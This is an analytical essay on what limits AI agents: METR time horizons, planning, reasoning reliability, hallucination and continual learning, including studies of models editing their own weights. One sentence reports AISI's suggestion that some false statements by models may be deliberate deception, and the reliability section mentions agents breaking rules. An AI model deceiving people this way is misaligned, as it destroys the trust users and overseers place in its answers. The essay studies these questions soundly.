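METR's results for Opus 4.5 could come from a hazard that falls as a task goes on, so that an agent that gets through the early part is likely to finish, or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard. Ord adopted the first explanation in February 2026 and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis, though he had raised the second in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose that Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and half an hour on the other 40%. It would then succeed 80% of the time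 at 27 minutes and 50% of the time at 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR found, even though its hazard never changes within any task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of the point. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, METR's curve cannot rule out a hazard that stays constant or even rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not help, because METR observes each task at only one length.

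Repeated attempts can help show whether the hazard, the rate at which a model fails as it works, is constant within a task. If it is, a model should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a similar two-hour task. If the rate of double success instead matches that of single attempts at 90-minute tasks, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In the older release, all five of the leading models showed signs of a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs started at different times. In the newer release, three of five did, and the effect disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also makes the strong assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Given these limits, the result, which comes from a single-author preprint, is best treated as a reason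 to doubt that hazards fall within a task.

In METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails all six attempts at one task and passes all six at another of the same length is more likely to lack something the first task needs than to be making random errors. For the same reason, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes does not mean that Opus 4.5 fails every typical half-hour task one time in five.

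People also depart from the half-life pattern. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord notes that the data also mix people of different ability, which would flatten the curve in the same way.

### What is known about planning

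Time horizons combine planning and execution in one number, so they don't directly measure how well models plan. The older evidence that models plan poorly comes from comparisons with symbolic planners, which are programs that take a formal list of possible actions and their effects and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. Sinha and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse than these programs. But somebody has to write the list first, and most office work doesn't come with one. Where a list exists, a model could hand the problem to a planner, which would be a workaround in the same sense as web search.

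Hassabis's complaint in January 2025 was about hierarchical planning, which means settling the large stages of a project first and working out the details of each stage later. Someone organising a conference picks a city and a date before booking rooms, and reconsiders those decisions if the venue becomes unavailable. Planning this way requires predicting the consequences of each choice, so people who think models lack a good world model also tend to doubt their planning. A system that could not plan this way would complete many individual tasks correctly but still fail to organise a workable conference.

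METR's longer tasks test some of this. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A plan written at the outset would fail, so an agent that succeeds must have revised its plan. However, I don't think success on these tasks shows that an agent can manage a project. METR chooses the goal, states it clearly and supplies a test for success, so the agent does not have to make the decisions at the top of the hierarchy.

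### Long tasks outside the test suite

Critics of METR's chart focus on how tidy its tasks are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, few require the agent to ration a limited resource, and none involve other agents. Of these differences, the lack of penalties matters most for compounding errors. If an agent can undo almost any action during testing, its measured time horizon overstates how long it could work in a setting where one wrong command deletes a customer's data.

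Company records show how large the gap may be. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents had roughly an even chance on tasks of two to four hours, when METR's chart put the best models at about a week. Naam argues from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is right about the exaggeration, but whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate you choose. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw METR's kind of curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October,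 doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon on the same curve rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but it fits Naam's claim, which is about 80% success.

Length also seems to matter less than the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These success rates differ much more than those for the two task lengths in October, although the types of work may also differ in length.

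Some efforts stall without any fatal error. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record. It then calculated the budget at which a person would become better value than the agent, and these budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 found a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, while METR estimates, very uncertainly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents could keep working, but additional spending produced smaller and smaller gains, and more careful execution would not fix this because they needed better ideas.

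Running a business tests even more abilities at once. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a Claude model managing a vending machine in Anthropic's Project Vend did not turn a profit. AISI also cites AI Village, where teams of agents take on projects such as raising money for charity, and says that such trials have tended to reveal surprising limitations. These trials are closer to the economic definition of AGI than any software test, but they are poor at showing why a model failed. A shop can lose money through bad pricing, forgotten orders or gullibility, and the accounts don't show which. AISI's summary uses METR's older estimate that horizons double every seven months, so it probably describes an earlier generation of models.

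### Is length a bottleneck of its own?

The best argument for treating long tasks as a separate bottleneck is that some failures appear only when tasks are long. One was self-conditioning, in which a model that was nearly perfect on its first step became unreliable because of what it had already written. If Zhao's result holds up, a hazard that rises during a task would be another. A month-long project will also outgrow any current context window, so the harness has to compress the earlier material and may lose something important.

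I think the evidence points more strongly the other way, at least for tasks of up to a few days. Models without reasoning still failed when Sinha and colleagues gave them the plan, so planning was not what limited them there. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the models they tested, without anyone having to invent a method specifically for long tasks. METR's original paper attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, the same two quantities that lengthen tasks in the table of repairs above. GPT-5's consistent failures on particular tasks look like missing skills, which would also hurt it on short tasks of the same type.

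If this is right, a forecaster should not add a separate delay for "long-horizon ability" on top of delays for reliability, memory and judgment, because that would count the same weaknesses twice. The case is weaker for work that lasts months, where there are few measurements and memory is most likely to fail. To test this, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths and running each version many times. If the failure rate per hour stayed flat, general improvements in reliability would be enough to let agents do longer tasks. If it climbed after the first few days, even in agents that rarely fail on shorter versions, long tasks would need a breakthrough of their own.

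## Reasoning that can be relied on

On tasks of up to a few days, most failures seem to come from weaknesses that also appear on short ones. Performance on these longer tasks therefore depends heavily on how far you can trust a model's reasoning about a single problem. A reliable model gets the right answer, gets it again when the question is repeated or reworded, and flags questions it can't answer. Benchmarks usually measure only average accuracy over many questions.

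### What an average score hides

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test. If it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and its attempts are independent, its chance of answering a given question correctly ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. But a model that always answers nine tenths of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong would also score 90%.

| | 90% chance on every question | Always right on nine tenths, always wrong on the rest |
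|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all ten tries | 35% | 90% |
| Right at least once in ten tries | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Right by majority vote of five tries | 99% | 90% |

Users of the model in the right-hand column can learn which jobs not to give it. The model in the middle column could fail at any job, but its users can make up for that by asking several times.

### Apple's puzzles

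The best-known evidence that reasoning breaks down comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

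On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models pulled ahead at medium sizes, but at larger sizes both kinds solved almost none. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near the collapse they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room left. Supplying the solution procedure did not help on Hanoi or checkers, the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

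The models must have become less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, because a fixed error rate cannot explain these results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by then, the same error rate per move would make about four in ten attempts at a 31-move solution fail. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. Familiarity may matter too. The same model could make 100 correct moves in Hanoi but went wrong after about four in the river puzzle, and the researchers suspect that large river puzzles are rare on the web.

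Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three objections:

- Long solutions strain a model's output limit, and some models had stopped early, explaining that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
- Some of the river puzzles had no solution.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution, several models solved Hanoi with 15 disks, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

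Lawsen was right that the larger river puzzles can't be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule, under which a boat that holds three people can carry at most five pairs across. Apple's researchers dropped the larger sizes from a revised version, but the models had already been failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. He estimates ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, so Apple's limit of 64,000 left room for a full solution to the 12-disk puzzle, and he concedes that most models failed well before that size. Stopping early also doesn't explain a wrong move 40 moves into a 255-move solution.

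The program is his best evidence, because a model that writes it correctly must have the procedure in some form. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably exist in the training data, and that a student who solves an integral with software has not shown that they understand integration. This is a fair reply if you want to know what the model can do unaided, but an employer would run the program to get the answer.

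Reports of failure can also come from faulty tests. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) first reported that GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, got 7 of 11 problems right when rules had chains of exceptions. The model got all 11 right in a rerun, and the researchers withdrew the earlier result because it was probably caused by a fault in their test software.

### Retests on newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested a later group of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy still drops abruptly once a puzzle passes a certain size, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning does not reliably prevent this. They think the abrupt drop suggests pattern matching, because a model that followed a procedure would get worse gradually.

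Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi weakens that inference. If a model follows the right procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. The drop is abrupt because the number of moves doubles with each disk.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Google DeepMind researchers Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They asked it to restack blocks and checked its plans with a standard validation program. It produced the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 blocks to assemble, while the classical planning programs they ran failed at about 25. To see whether the model was relying on familiar words such as "unstack", they rewrote the problems as abstract graphs. It still found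 shortest plans, but it started failing at about 90 blocks and failed consistently beyond 150.

On the ordinary version, its failures were scattered among its successes, and it solved about 58% of the whole set. (The paper says its successful plans were the shortest possible, but also reports that only 21% of problems were solved that way, which is hard to reconcile.) Failures like these suggest unreliability more than an inability to plan.

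### Hard mathematics and easy questions

Scores on hard mathematics have meanwhile risen almost to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces FrontierMath, a set of original problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

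A score this high leaves little room for inconsistency on the test itself. Even if the remaining errors were spread evenly over all the problems, Astra would have a 78% chance of getting a typical problem right ten times out of ten. A model with this score very likely can sustain a long argument too. But the score does not show whether a model admits when it can't solve a problem. It also doesn't show whether a model can fill in the obvious things that everyday questions often leave unsaid, because a well-written mathematics problem states everything the solver needs.

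*BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense of that kind. On questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 73%. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 answers. The gap between those two models may therefore be only four answers. The models tested also predate Astra. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that progress in mathematics carries over to simple questions.

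### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Language models can give wrong answers even when they are allowed not to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace the problem first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. You can turn any language model into a sorter of true and false statements by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. If the training data don't contain enough information to sort the statements correctly, the model will also produce false ones:

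$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate when it sorts an equal mix of true and false statements. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each birthday has 364 wrong dates. $\delta$ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small.

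Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on how developers grade models after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model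 was more than 50% sure. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions in SimpleQA, which tests models on obscure facts without internet access. Claude models hallucinated much less often, though still more than people. These rates are a year old and hard to interpret without the matching abstention rates, because a model can hallucinate less simply by declining more questions. But the difference between companies suggests that developers can reduce the problem with methods they already have. AISI raises the possibility that some false statements are deliberate deception, in which case more knowledge would not help.

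### Has reliability kept up with ability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from average accuracy. They took four headings from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs go the same way.
- Robustness: whether performance survives rewording, faulty tools and changed data formats.
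- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Running as agents, the models attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, each five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings and made tools fail at random.

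Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, and newer models broke fewer rules. Newer models' confidence also came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Repeated runs still gave different results, and some models still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

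The consistency measure may understate progress. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on ability, so an agent that fails at everything scores 1. Suppose an old agent always succeeds on three tasks in ten and always fails on the rest, while a new one always succeeds on six and succeeds half the time on the other four. Average consistency falls from 1 to 0.6, although you can depend on the new agent for twice as many tasks. This effect may partly explain why the researchers found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

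Their study is therefore good evidence that agents' behaviour has not become much more repeatable, but weaker evidence that the number of jobs you can safely hand over to them has stalled. OpenAI's internal records are more direct evidence of a stall, because the estimated 80% time horizon barely moved between March and October 2026, though that estimate is based on very little data.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be reliable, since its answers would always be consistent, but they point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic work. FrontierMath is now close to being an exception, but customer service is not. Performance in customer service is also difficult to measure. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so this study used only the other 26.

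### What extra reliability costs

The simplest remedy is to ask several times and take the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to solve Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, called MAKER, treated each move as a separate task and collected answers until one was ahead by *k* votes. It also discarded answers that showed warning signs. If there are only two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, the right answer wins the vote with probability

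$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing every move. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about four answers per move on average, instead of one.

Voting fails when the attempts share the same mistake. If a model has a 40% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, a majority vote of five attempts lowers that to 32%. Few jobs also divide into steps as neatly as the Tower of Hanoi. A program can compare two proposed disk moves, but two market analyses may differ in every sentence and both be sound.

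A separate checker can catch mistakes that voting would repeat. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the checker passes 875 answers, of which 98% are right, and leaves 125 for someone to redo. A checker that is also a language model may miss the same mistakes the first model makes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes sound checks, whose approval guarantees that a step is correct, from debate between models, in which a message can be persuasive but wrong.

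Formal proof is the strictest reliable check on reasoning. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step of an argument, so the argument can be trusted even if its author is unreliable. But someone has to translate the problem into the formal language, and a valid proof of a mistranslated claim is useless. Most office work can't be translated this way, so formal proof can't be used to check it.

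Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide use of coding assistants despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be useful when somebody checks its work, yet unacceptable when nobody does. However, checking everything uses up much of the time saved. Reviewers could check only the answers the model is unsure about, but on the customer-service tasks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures.

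### A new architecture or more engineering

Marcus has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind*, which Apple's researchers cite, that the trouble lies in how neural networks work. In algebra, a rule applies to *x* whatever the value of *x*. Marcus thinks that standard networks can't operate on variables this way, so they learn patterns from examples and become unreliable when a case is too different from those examples. He favours hybrids that combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules exactly. His account fits well with the Apple models that failed even when given the procedure, and with the agents that were thrown off by reworded instructions.

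Gemini's success on the disguised block problems fits it less well. Khoja and Hiscott base their case for ordinary engineering partly on the gap in hallucination rates between companies. Rabanser and colleagues offer some support by suggesting that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them, though companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

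The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a model that writes and runs a program already combines a neural network with a symbolic system. For any job that a program can do or check, a good harness could supply much of the reliability Marcus wants without a breakthrough. The disagreement matters more for work that nobody can reduce to a program. The best evidence there would come from training models directly for consistency and for recognising their own failures, the two qualities that Rabanser and colleagues found had improved least. If neither improved despite a serious effort, Marcus's explanation would look much stronger.

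## Learning and remembering after training

Even a model that reasoned perfectly would start each job with no memory of the last one, because its weights are frozen and its context ends with the session. Developers could keep training the model on what happens at work, using the same software that first trained it, but new training tends to damage what a model already knows.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

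Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. A model with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose the model multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1.

Now we train the model on a new example, in which the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the right answer is 3. The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 on the old one.

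Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, so the model could have learned both. Training missed that solution because it used only the new example. If we mix the old example back in, a method called replay, training finds the weights that fit both. A language model has billions of weights, most of which contribute to many skills. To protect those skills with replay, a company would have to retrain the model on examples of everything it can already do whenever it learned something new. Making smaller changes to the weights also reduces forgetting, but then the model learns less from each new example. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones.

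Companies have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Thousands of customers may share one set of weights, and what a model learns from one customer's confidential files should not change another customer's answers. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a model that keeps learning is also harder to check for dangerous abilities before release, because it could acquire them afterwards.

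### Storing experience as text

The simplest alternative is to leave the whole history in the context window. Nothing is lost while it fits, and the model can consult the exact wording of a correction from hours ago. But a standard Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the comparisons needed to read it.

Work also fills a context window quickly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models repeatedly play a board game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model uses several times 250,000 tokens on it, so a million-token window would hold about two playthroughs at most.

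When the context window fills up, the harness usually prompts the model to summarise the history and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary takes up less space than the full history, but the model has to predict what will matter later when writing it. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel complains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary did not include the reason for the change.

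Keeping more of the raw history doesn't always help, though. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction when the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Some models may be able to use details that distract others.

Notes can outlast a session, and a person can read and correct them. The model may write the notes itself, or separate software may store them. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from each step and later retrieves those that seem most relevant. Such systems miss anything that was not recorded or that the search fails to find. Models can also take poor notes. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit its board-game test, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in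 them.

Good notes may not be enough either. In July 2026, Epoch AI gave models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives but still did far worse than an expert. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So the July models struggled partly because they had trouble turning general advice into good moves, and better memory alone would not fix that.

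Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. That is a sensible place to start, because adding text takes few resources and can be undone. But a model that reads the same advice before every job has not become more skilled, and the advice takes up part of its context window each time.

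### Storing experience in the weights

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without overwriting its original weights. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a square table of weights, *W*, with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. Training adjusts only those numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a company could keep one adapter for each customer or job. But an active adapter can still disturb old skills, and two adapters trained on different jobs may interfere with each other when combined.

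Repeated fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, would make the lessons part of the model. In a reply beneath Patel's essay, an *AI 2027* writer suggests that a company might fine-tune its model every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real jobs. The writer calls the first version "janky" and expects more elegant methods to replace it. This route needs no new kind of network, but each run could make the model forget some of what it had learned, and somebody has to turn messy records of work into useful training examples.

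A model can write those examples itself. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an earlier system, SEAL, in which a model writes synthetic training data and chooses training settings, and ordinary training then produces an adapter. One document can become many exercises, but mistakes in the exercises can also enter the weights. SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, so it shows that a model can help teach itself something, but not that it can accumulate lessons over months.

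Google's Nested Learning changes the network itself, using memory blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks can adapt to the current session while slow ones preserve what the model learned long ago, so one unusual day is less likely to overwrite an old skill. The hard part is deciding what to pass from the fast blocks to the slow ones, because the model loses what it learned on the job if too little passes and loses its other knowledge if too much does.

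### Models that edit themselves

In November 2026, two groups reported that a language model could improve itself by editing its weights directly, without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model from the openly available Qwen3.5 family its own graded answers to mathematics problems and the ability to run code on its weights. The model could propose a change, run the edited and unedited versions on the same problems, and compare the results. The software blocked ordinary training, so any change had to come from code the model wrote.

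In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. With eight answers to each problem, that is about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even allowing for the fact that this edit was picked as the best.

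The model learned something narrower than the paper's language about lifelong self-improvement suggests. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. The unedited model sometimes repeated a sentence hundreds of times without answering. Stopping this repetition is useful, but it is closer to tuning the model than to teaching it a new skill. A higher token limit might have let the model finish some of the same answers. Each session also started from the original weights, so the rise over eight sessions does not show that improvements build on one another.

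In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model examined the copy and identified the damaged table of weights. Its repair brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair also changed 19 healthy tables, and without those changes accuracy would have been 55%. The damage was easy to spot, since the largest weight in the faulty table was 1,397 times the typical one. But the repair also restored most of the copy's accuracy on image tasks, although the model had tested the copy only on text.

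Smaller models failed at both jobs. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, while those with 4 billion and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise. This suggests the ability improves with size, but the evidence comes from one model family and only a few sessions per size. The paper is dated 19 November 2026, and no independent replication has turned up.

Zhang and Li did something similar with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, but let improvements accumulate. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote eight candidate edits. The software kept the one that did best on a hidden set of 500 problems, and the edited model wrote the next round's candidates. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. They give no margin of error, and the fifth round produced no improvement on the hidden set. The model, the problems and the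 procedure all differ from those in the earlier study, so this is related evidence rather than a replication.

The two results show that a model can sometimes diagnose a fault in its own behaviour and store the fix without using more compute per answer. Neither shows a model remembering what a client asked for last month. Both groups gave their models hundreds or thousands of problems with known answers, whereas an employee usually gets a few remarks from a manager.

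### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can score well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each problem. The difference is the gain, expressed as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

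If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%.

The benchmark has six series of tasks, covering software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. An agent that works this out can answer later questions with fewer queries, which raises its score. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

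This table shows the average gains, in percent, for the two models tested with several kinds of memory, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers reported them.

| Memory method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| Company's own coding agent, with automatic compaction | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Notepad kept by the model | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |
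| Mem0 | – | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | – | 8.6 ± 2.5 |

Plain in-context learning did at least as well as any of the more elaborate systems. The researchers conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true of the notepads and probably of ACE, but Mem0 matched in-context learning on gain. ACE was the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

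These averages combine very different results across tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history clearly learned to forecast sales and to map which radio channels were in use. It gained almost nothing in poker, the software project or the disease studies, although experts had judged that each series contained something learnable. In the disease studies, misleading correlations seemed to hurt every system's performance. Across the benchmark, agents often persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them.

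The researchers also measured stability and plasticity. Stability was how well a system did on the first problem after conditions changed, when only older lessons could help. Plasticity was how quickly it then adapted. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying lessons over but adapted less well. Systems with the full history adapted faster, but GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing. Notes and raw history may therefore suit different jobs, even though raw history did better on average.

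Even a perfect learner could not reach 100%, so a gain of 25% is less poor than it sounds. In the radio series, for example, a full score requires knowing about all 13 channels from the start, but some hardly transmit until late in the series. A more serious limit on the benchmark as evidence about bottlenecks is that all the systems tested stored their experience as text, so the results do not show whether adapters or other weight updates would have done better. Each series also contains only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee faces in a year.

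Other tests from 2026 vary the kind of experience. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) want an agent to reuse relevant experience without interference from irrelevant experience. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), their benchmark uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether agents can combine lessons from different tasks. The control is valuable because it is hard to tell from an ordinary work log whether a later success came from an earlier lesson or an easier problem.

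*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked tasks in each of five fields. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much it helped varied greatly between models and fields. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models across several harnesses and memory systems and found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. A memory system that fails with one model may therefore work with the next.

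### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Of these measurements, results changed fastest on EBR-bench, the board-game test described above. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game, and because it relies mostly on cards, so poor vision is not the main obstacle. A model plays ten times. It can use the first eight playthroughs to explore and take notes, and only the better of its last two scores counts.

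At the launch on 1 July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. One reason was that they tried few kinds of deck. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. The other reason was that the models took too much damage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for expert players and 3.5 for random play.

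Later that month, Epoch AI added a comparison that isolates learning. Models also play a short run of two games, both of which count, and the learning score is the long-run result minus the short-run result. In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in the long run than in the short one under one set of conditions, and other frontier models completed two to three more. Epoch also observed that more capable models took better notes.

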